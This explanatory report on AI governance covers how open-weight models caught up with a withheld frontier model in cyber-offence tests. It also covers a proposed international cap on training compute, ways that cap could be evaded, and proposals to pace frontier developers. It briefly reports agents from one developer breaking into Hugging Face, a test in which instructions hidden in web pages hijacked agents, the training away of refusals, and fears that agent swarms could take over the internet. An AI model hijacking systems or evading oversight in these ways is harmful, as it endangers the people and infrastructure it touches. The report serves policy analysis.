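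In July scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind. scaling01 also forecast that, on their own trends, Moonshot and Zhipu would reach Mythos Preview's general level in late December 2026, almost nine months after its release. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave March 2027, or 11 months after the release, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. The forecasts depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic published only a score on its own version of the index.

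### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

No open model had caught up with the withheld models in the official cyber tests of July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Mythos Preview had originally completed it three times, but with so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. However, Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

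Kimi K3's weakness was clearer on ExploitBench. The test gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

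Newer open models have narrowed the gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open model, security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out the underlying flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Three months earlier, Kimi K3 had failed to take control through any of the V8 flaws. The two results are not directly comparable, because the browsers differ and GLM-5.3 could use the fixes to locate the flaws.

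In November the testing company Vals gave models hacking tasks on simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The models were following multi-step instructions, which is probably easier than planning an attack alone. An Israeli security firm found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models at exploiting flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* names closed models only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the result can't be extended to Mythos Preview.

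Barry's estimate is also too imprecise to show whether GLM-5.3 is just below Mythos Preview's level or close to it. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, and Mythos Preview came out within that period, on 7 April.

Open models have probably caught up with Mythos Preview in general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, and scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview is only about one point better than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. If so, an open model reached Mythos Preview's general level in about seven months, somewhat sooner than the central forecasts. The restriction seems to have stayed effective at least until the summer for the cyber abilities that worried Anthropic, but the autumn results suggest that little of the advantage will remain by early 2027.

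### After the weights are public

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within days of an order, but no order can do that to Kimi K3, because anyone may have a copy. Kimi K3's developer also can no longer watch for misuse or ban users.

People who have a model's weights can train away its refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat, but AISI did not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers just asked again. Kimi K3 never refused to develop attacks in the joint tests.

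Hardware is a barrier to running the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Holding them in memory takes about 18 H100s, far more than a hobbyist owns, although a criminal group could rent them. Hosted access is cheaper than renting the hardware. At the developers' posted prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

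Smaller models then bring the same capability to ordinary computers. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how long this takes. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. The model scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, so this level of capability took at least ten months to reach such a card, compared with about four months to reach open models of any size.

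This estimate is based on one model whose true score could be between 141 and 151. Compressing the weights to 4 bits usually lowers performance somewhat, and a small model's score can overstate its general ability. Still, if the pattern holds, a capability requires rented or professional hardware for only about half a year after the first open model has it. After that, a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers would no longer cover everyone who could run such a model.

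### Did restrictions push users towards open models?

Critics argue that the restrictions drive customers to open models, which nobody can switch off. The main figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. The three big American laboratories' share of its traffic fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June.

Most of that fall came before the June order against Fable 5, so the order cannot have caused it. The likelier reasons are that open models had become good enough for much everyday coding and cost less. For the cyber tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than a large company with a contract, so its figures probably exaggerate the shift across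 the whole market.

Restrictions do matter to some users, including defenders, who can turn to open models to get around them. The security firm Hacktron began testing open models because it feared that the government would put export controls on closed ones or that developers would limit them without notice. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini), the firm says that Fable 5 blocks security work outright, but that hidden limits are worse because the model quietly does a poor job and nobody can tell why. In Hacktron's test on a web application with 15 known flaws, open models still trailed the best closed ones by a narrow margin.

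### Giving defenders a head start

A restriction gives defenders months at best, so its value depends on how they use that time. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their own defence. Early access is the most direct help. A company that gets Mythos Preview in April can look for flaws in its own software before an open model can find them.

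After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, ship it and persuade users to install it. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that attackers can now exploit the delays between these steps. A programme that finds thousands of flaws produces thousands of fixes, and any fix that becomes public before users receive it can guide an attack. Software makers also need to shorten that interval, or their early access will help attackers too.

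The strain was visible in October, when researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes people and money rushing into patching and expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time. He sees reports of overstretched emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures do not show how many of the flaws open models helped to find, or whether attackers had found them first.

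Limited access also leaves most defenders out. A bank or browser maker may get into a programme like Daybreak, but a hospital or small software project probably won't. Open models partly fill that gap. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. One critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both can be right, because software companies patch faster than hospitals do. The months gained by withholding a model are therefore most useful to organisations that can act in that time.

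### Safeguards before release

Developers could try to leave dangerous abilities out of a model before they publish it, but that is difficult for cyber skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming. AISI says that no current method guarantees safety and recommends combining several, such as changes in training, outside audits and staged access.

Developers can also test what an attacker could do with a model's weights. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and compared the result with other open models. Another open model already performed about as well, and OpenAI concluded that its release would add little risk. The test is realistic because it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. The comparison is less reassuring because each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases that each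 add a little capability could together make a dangerous capability public.

Built-in safeguards are more useful for people who want to run a model safely. The safety company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or document could take over a model working as an agent. With up to 15 attempts, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Better training before release would protect a business that hosts its own copy of an open model, but it would do little against a thief who retrains the copy.

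### Restricting open models by country

The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open-source models. Because the strongest open models are Chinese, one response would be to bar Americans from using foreign ones. A government might do this to keep insecure or untrustworthy models out of important systems. But country of origin is a poor guide to whether a model is secure or trustworthy, since the model that did worst in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions was American.

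A ban would do even less to stop attackers, who would ignore it and could download the weights from any country that allows them. It would mainly bind companies that obey the law, including security firms and small organisations that have no access to the restricted American models. By Raschka's figures, they would have to use open models six months behind instead of three.

China's proposed export controls on its own models could have a larger effect, provided they stop developers from publishing weights, because neither the Chinese nor the American government could recall models that are already public. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had stayed private, the best open model in December would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the open-weight lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. Defenders would have about three more months to prepare for each new capability. That gain could be smaller if American companies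 published stronger models to win Chinese developers' former customers, or larger if American open developers have been learning from the Chinese releases and would fall behind without them.

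## A proposed international cap on training compute

The limits described so far each apply to some countries, companies or models, so other developers can carry on. An international cap on training compute would apply to everyone. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades, and they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

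Such a cap would fail if anyone anywhere trained a single dangerous model. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, bases the analysis in *The Closing Window* on a cap of this kind.

### What the draft would restrict

The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
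| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a quarter of the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to allow for better algorithms. They count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

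Within 120 days, each country would have to gather its AI chips into declared data centres that inspectors can visit. Clusters no larger than 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes) would be exempt. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller non-exempt clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

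Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the data centres, inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training over unmonitored sites, or improving AI chips. Countries that break the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on their AI hardware.

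### How long sixteen chips stay below the cap

At an H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 40% utilisation, the largest unmonitored cluster completes in a year

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is a fifth of the cap. Better algorithms close that fivefold gap in ln(5)/ln(a) years, where a is again the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. That is about 18 months if a is 3 and five months if a is 60, the two ends of the range Barnett uses. From then on, a year of training on 16 unmonitored chips produces a model as capable as 10²⁴ FLOP could produce when the agreement began.

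The year of training adds to the wait, but a developer can shorten the total by choosing when to start. After a wait of s years, training takes 5/aˢ years. The total is shortest when training lasts 1/ln(a) years. At the threefold rate, the developer would then have a finished model about two and a half years after the agreement begins, and at the sixtyfold rate, about one year after.

Scher and colleagues more generously assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which would let the same 16 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Better algorithms would close the remaining twofold gap in about eight months at the threefold rate and two months at the sixtyfold rate.

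Developers who obey the cap also benefit from better algorithms. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match R1 by spring 2026, about 15 months after R1's release. If the speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 is right, a run of the same size could match GPT-5 by mid-2029, or by mid-2027 at a tenfold rate. These dates are too early if many of the algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs.

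### Lowering the cap or restricting research

One response is to lower the limits as algorithms improve. The table shows the limits needed to hold capability constant if algorithms improve at the threefold rate.

| Years after the start | Cap on training | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | less than one H100 |

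At the sixtyfold rate, the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink to a single chip in eight months.

Each reduction in the chip limit gives inspectors many more owners to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find. They consider it unclear whether inspectors could find those with 1,000, and think the task may become quite difficult below 100. They already expect the limit of 16 chips to be challenging to enforce. If the limit kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

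Either the US or China could block a lasting reduction in the limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both countries consented.

The alternative is to slow the improvement of algorithms, which is why the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a cap last. They also worry about sudden advances, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. An advance of that size would make the technical body's thresholds out of date with little warning.

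If research restrictions worked perfectly, *a* would be 1 and the cap would never erode. If they slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the fivefold gap would last four years instead of 18 months. There is no good evidence on how much they would slow progress, because nobody has tried to restrict AI research on this scale.

### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress without a ban on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looked for evidence of this in 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many would have been possible under various caps.

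About half of the 36 methods would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 used negligible FLOP. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Methods that use negligible FLOP can still require many chips. Microsoft's ZeRO, for example, which divides a model's training among chips, ran on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. By contrast, all the experiments in the original transformer paper together used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would complete in under two hours.

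Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count may even exaggerate their effect, because researchers under a cap could run fewer experiments or use their chips for longer. But it may also understate the effect, because it omits failed experiments and most later tests of whether a method works at large scale. The study also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of closed developers. Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, since some save far more compute than others.

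Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the compute used rose by a factor of 2.5 a year and the speed of the hardware by a factor of 2.1. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The draft's cap might then slow research more, but it applies to each training run separately, so a researcher could spread 10²⁴ FLOP over many smaller experiments. The list of approved techniques would restrict research more tightly, because nobody could lawfully test an unlisted method in a run above 10²² FLOP.

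A cap would also keep researchers from getting the full benefit of methods that work best in large runs, if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right about how much those methods matter. That would lower *a*, but probably not to 1.

### Training across many small clusters

Someone could also exceed the cap by linking clusters that are each too small to monitor. Ten clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $5 million in total at 2025 prices and complete 10²⁴ FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way, but inspectors would have to detect it.

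Training across distant sites is normally slow because the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that needed far less communication. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then compared it with the shared version. From each block of 4,096 changes, the site sent only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller, so ordinary internet connections were enough.

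The table lists four large runs of this kind. The FLOP totals come from the European Commission's approximation, 6 × P × D.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Participants with at least eight B200s each |
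| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run yet by participants around the world. It used about half of the draft's cap, but each participant would have had to register, because their eight B200s were slightly faster than the draft's threshold of 16 H100s. Pluralis-8B used only a fortieth of the cap but is more worrying for inspectors, because a contributor with one graphics card is far below any limit on clusters. *Agora* (2026) describes how the developers split the model into stages on different machines and compressed the signals between them about a hundredfold. The run took 40 days and used more than twice the 10²² FLOP above which the draft requires approval.

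The loss of efficiency from these methods is less certain. In the Pluralis-8B run, the training loss stayed close to that of a comparison run at a single site. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which used nearly twice as much compute. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored lower, with 80.6% against 84.3%. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and three years of better data and methods should have given the newer model a large advantage. Because the training data and recipes differ, the scores cannot show how much of that advantage Covenant-72B lost by training over the internet.

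Some distributed training runs have gone badly. Psyche Consilience used more than three times the compute of LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained conventionally in a data centre, and scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues reported. But even if distributed training wasted half of all compute, the ten hidden clusters would reach the cap within a year.

A site with more memory can hold a larger model and needs to communicate less with other sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that 50 older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so a limit on speed alone would leave A100s as a good option for evaders. The draft therefore limits memory as well. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious data traffic, but that competent evaders might be able to disguise it.

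### Which changes governments could reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain and judges whether governments could reverse each one. This table shows those that affect a training cap most directly.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Operators learn to deceive the monitoring of chips | Yes |
| Chips spread beyond the reach of inspectors | With difficulty |
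| Training across distant clusters becomes practical | With difficulty |
| Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| Algorithms become more efficient | Almost impossible |
| New methods or more inference compute replace training compute | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

These are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind most of them is straightforward. Governments can search for hidden chips or install better monitors, but they cannot erase knowledge of an algorithm once it has been published.

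Finding hidden chips could be very demanding. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies can reliably find clusters of that size. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace because they leave few sales or financial records. Barnett thinks some governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban. New chips should be easier to track than old ones as long as so few factories make them.

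The cap would not cover gains from more inference compute, but monitoring data centres would limit this problem. An operator who needed thousands of chips for a model to reach a dangerous result through reasoning would have to run it where inspectors could watch. The proposal would offer no protection against a model that could reach such a result with 16 chips.

The same cluster could run a dangerous model that somebody had already trained. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, which fits within the draft's memory limit for unmonitored clusters. Deleting the original model would not be enough, because a large training run creates many copies and saved versions, and no known method would let one government prove to another that it had destroyed them all.

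Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm, substantially help develop a model that can, or be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research would therefore qualify, and it would also weaken restrictions that apply to human researchers. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. The draft's permission to keep using existing models depends on that judgement, which becomes less certain with each new generation of models.

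Limits on further training would help only partly. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as the original run, as such enhancements usually do, improving a model of R1's size would take 4 × 10²² FLOP. That exceeds the amount allowed without approval, but 16 unmonitored H100s could complete the training in about ten weeks.

### Checking how chips are used

Inspectors could begin with simple methods such as counting chips, installing cameras and measuring power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could also record every job, so that inspectors could rerun some jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the records accounted for nearly all of the chips' working time, the operator could show that too little remained for a banned training run. Governments would first have to build a facility for these reruns that both sides trusted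 to keep their secrets safe.

A cruder method is to group chips, for example in sets of 128, and allow very little data to pass between groups. The chips could still generate text for users, because text takes up little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Compressed training of the kind used for Covenant-72B makes this method less reliable, because it reduces the data that distant chips must exchange.

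Software may also be able to recognise training from a chip's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, as a government breaking a treaty would.

The strongest proposed method is to build a tamper-resistant meter into each chip to count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. During those five and a half to eight years, algorithms improving threefold a year would cut the compute needed for a given capability at least 400-fold. A capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 16 H100s less than five days.

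Retrofitting could be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that developers could design and test one type of secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Until this processor or something similar is ready, the treaty would depend on inspectors with regular access to the machines, or on switching the machines off.

### Objections and replies

Many critics would doubt that the US and China would let each other's inspectors into sensitive data centres. Barnett agrees that leaders are unlikely to accept this today. Scher and colleagues reply that the Cold War rivals accepted hundreds of inspections under the START I nuclear treaty, and that leaders would accept similar measures if they believed AI carried even a 10% risk of human extinction. The draft would allow less physical access at sensitive sites, and it could follow years of smaller steps such as sharing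 the locations of data centres. But nuclear treaties are an imperfect guide, because a few racks of chips are much easier to hide than missile silos.

Restricting research would burden many people who do not intend to build anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview many of them and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and leading chip companies employ around a million. The draft would permit work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, though the same technique can often improve both a medical model and a general one.

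Scher and colleagues cite secrecy laws for nuclear weapons and past US controls on encryption as precedents. The encryption example also supports their critics, since the government failed to keep the RSA algorithm restricted. They admit that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers could be hard to detect. Still, most researchers want to obey the law, so restrictions could slow progress considerably without stopping every secret project.

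A third concern is that a government able to track chips, training runs and researchers for decades could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider the alternative worse, because superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power. They would limit abuse by keeping the rules narrow and having several countries help enforce them. Their argument is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, since decades of surveillance would then add little safety. Even someone who accepts the risk could object that, if the research restrictions failed, the controls would have to reach smaller and smaller computers.

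Others might find the draft too permissive, because it leaves powerful chips in place. A country that abandoned the treaty could use them to train a banned model before others could respond. Destroying the chips and their factories might add a decade or more to the time this would take, but it would also end the useful services the chips provide. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring as a compromise. Their draft would require a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters, although a government determined to leave might refuse.

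### No clear point of no return

Barnett finds no clear indicator of when it would become too late to impose a cap. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, or how to test whether a model could set off dangerous advances in AI research. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had waited too long.

Barnett therefore recommends that governments act early, starting with measures that cost much less than a halt. They could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They could also encourage small companies to rent chips from large cloud providers instead of buying their own, which would leave fewer sites to inspect later. These steps would reduce the problem of hidden chips but would not slow algorithmic progress.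 If compute requirements fall as fast as the higher estimates suggest, and governments only prepare for a cap without imposing one, developers could become able to train a dangerous model without the hardware being tracked.

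## Slowing the leading developers while others continue

A worldwide cap on training needs inspectors and China's consent. The leading American developers could slow down without either, because a company can pause its own work and Congress can regulate American companies. But other developers may continue, and a careful developer that gives up six months of progress gains little safety if a less careful rival uses those months to reach the same capability.

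### What pacing would involve

Most of the current debate began in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because models increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also worried by the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

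Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators. The rest of the plan depends on other parties, since he also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits and governments to seek an understanding with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that companies may need antitrust exemptions to coordinate, and that Amodei favours checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a model that had reached a set level of capability would have to show specific safety properties before it could advance or go on sale.

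In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

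How far such a wait sets a developer back depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, 90 days of work with the old model achieve what the new one would have achieved in 75, so the wait sets the developer back 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets the developer back 45 days. The rule therefore slows developers little today but would slow them much more if AI self-improvement sped up sharply.

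Most proposals for national regulation would require less than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists several measures, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and calls them relatively cheap. Such rules would hardly change the gap between American and Chinese developers. The question of whether the US can slow down without falling behind China applies to proposals for pacing or pausing development.

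### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, begins her critique of the debate with this claim.

Taken literally, the claim implies that the leading developers can slow down until the others catch up. If Chinese developers trail by seven months and continue at full speed, American developers could stop completely for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before losing their lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thinks the lead is too small to give up any of it. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

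A company that slows down alone has even less time to spare, because its closest rivals are American. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports his view that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That is the main reason he wants regulation to cover all of them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that only established companies could afford to comply, so the rules would stifle newcomers. Congress could exempt newcomers, but any that grew quickly would then become US rivals that did not have to slow down.

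### What a cut in compute costs

One way to slow developers is to limit the compute they use. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, somewhat faster than the long-run trend, and algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor *a* a year. A developer whose compute falls to 1/x of what it would have been drops behind its own earlier schedule by

12 × ln(x) / ln(5a) months.

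If only compute improves, *a* is 1, and a single halving delays the developer by 12 × ln(2)/ln(5), or about 5 months. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the delay is about 3 months. The developer then progresses at its old rate but stays about 3 months behind where it would have been.

Under a freeze, the developer's compute stays constant while the original schedule calls for more every month, so the delay keeps growing.

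| Limit on the leader | Delay if only compute grows | Delay if efficiency also triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Compute halved once | 5 months | 3 months |
| Compute cut tenfold once | 17 months | 10 months |
| Compute frozen for six months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Compute frozen for a year | 12 months | 7 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, for two years | 10 months | 6 months |

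With efficiency gains, a halving would leave four months of a seven-month lead even if no rival slowed down. A freeze would eliminate the lead in just under a year.

These figures are probably too low for a cut that also applies to research, because developers need compute to find better algorithms. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Avi Parrack, 2026) estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as another does research about 1.9 times as fast, so research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Halving research compute would therefore slow research by about 30%. Efficiency would then improve by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 3, adding about 1.4 months of delay for every year the cut lasted.

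Other omissions have the opposite effect. A company could keep buying chips during a freeze and make up some of the lost progress with a very large training run afterwards. It could also shift effort to better data and longer reasoning, which a limit on training compute may not cover. The formula also assumes steady growth. If AI is speeding up its own development, a month's delay late in the process means losing more capability than a month's delay early on, for both leaders and followers.

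### Followers who learn from the leader

The budget reading of Amodei's claim assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed whatever American ones did. In December 2026, ChinaTalk disputed this, arguing that much of Chinese developers' speed comes from being behind. They distil American models, reuse proven methods and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would lose some of this benefit.

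Chinese models trail by six to seven months, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 without this help. ChinaTalk rejects the objection that Chinese developers keep up because they use compute more efficiently, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that laboratories with little compute have no obvious reason to find better algorithms faster than laboratories that can run more experiments.

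ChinaTalk applies these estimates to two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what developers can use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects these limits to erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

How much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down depends on whether distillation recovers a fixed share of the lag or a fixed number of months, which the estimates leave open. Compute alone predicts that Chinese models would trail by about 13 months, and distillation seems to cut that in half, to 6.5. Halving American compute would reduce the predicted lag to about 10 months. If distillation always recovers half of the predicted lag, Chinese models would then trail by 5 months, and the US would lose only 1.5 months of its lead. If distillation always recovers 6.5 months, they would trail by 3.5 months, and the followers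 would not have slowed at all. The case for pacing is therefore much stronger if the share is fixed. The experiments with DeepSeek-R1 can't show which is right, because they measure only what students gained from one teacher at one time.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, developers build at full speed but hold each model back for longer to test it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and Chinese developers match it in October, seven months after release. If the company instead releases it in September and Chinese developers still need seven months with the released model, they match it the following April. The company's true lead, counted from when it finished the model, grows from nine months to 15. ChinaTalk is more cautious than this example suggests. It expects release delays to preserve the true lead and says they might widen it.

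The gain from delay is also limited in that example, because Chinese developers would have matched the American model by about April or May even with no American model to learn from. Holding the model back beyond September would gain almost nothing more. After an extra year's delay, a Chinese model of the same strength could reach the public only a month or two after the American one.

Drafting has a similar effect on Amodei's bound for a complete stop. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers could catch up in about seven months, but they would then have nothing better to copy. They would pull ahead between then and 13 or 14 months after the stop, depending on how well they could use their new capabilities to make further progress.

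Pacing American developers might also slow open-weight models from the rest of the world. *America First* finds this very plausible, but relies on one researcher's rough estimate.

### How rivals could keep going

Companies that copy the leading developers' models may stop doing so. ByteDance has already stopped distilling other companies' models, and the Hindustan Times notes that ByteDance's other businesses let it offer inferior models while it becomes more self-sufficient. A long American slowdown would give other Chinese companies a reason to stop distilling too, since they would gain less from it.

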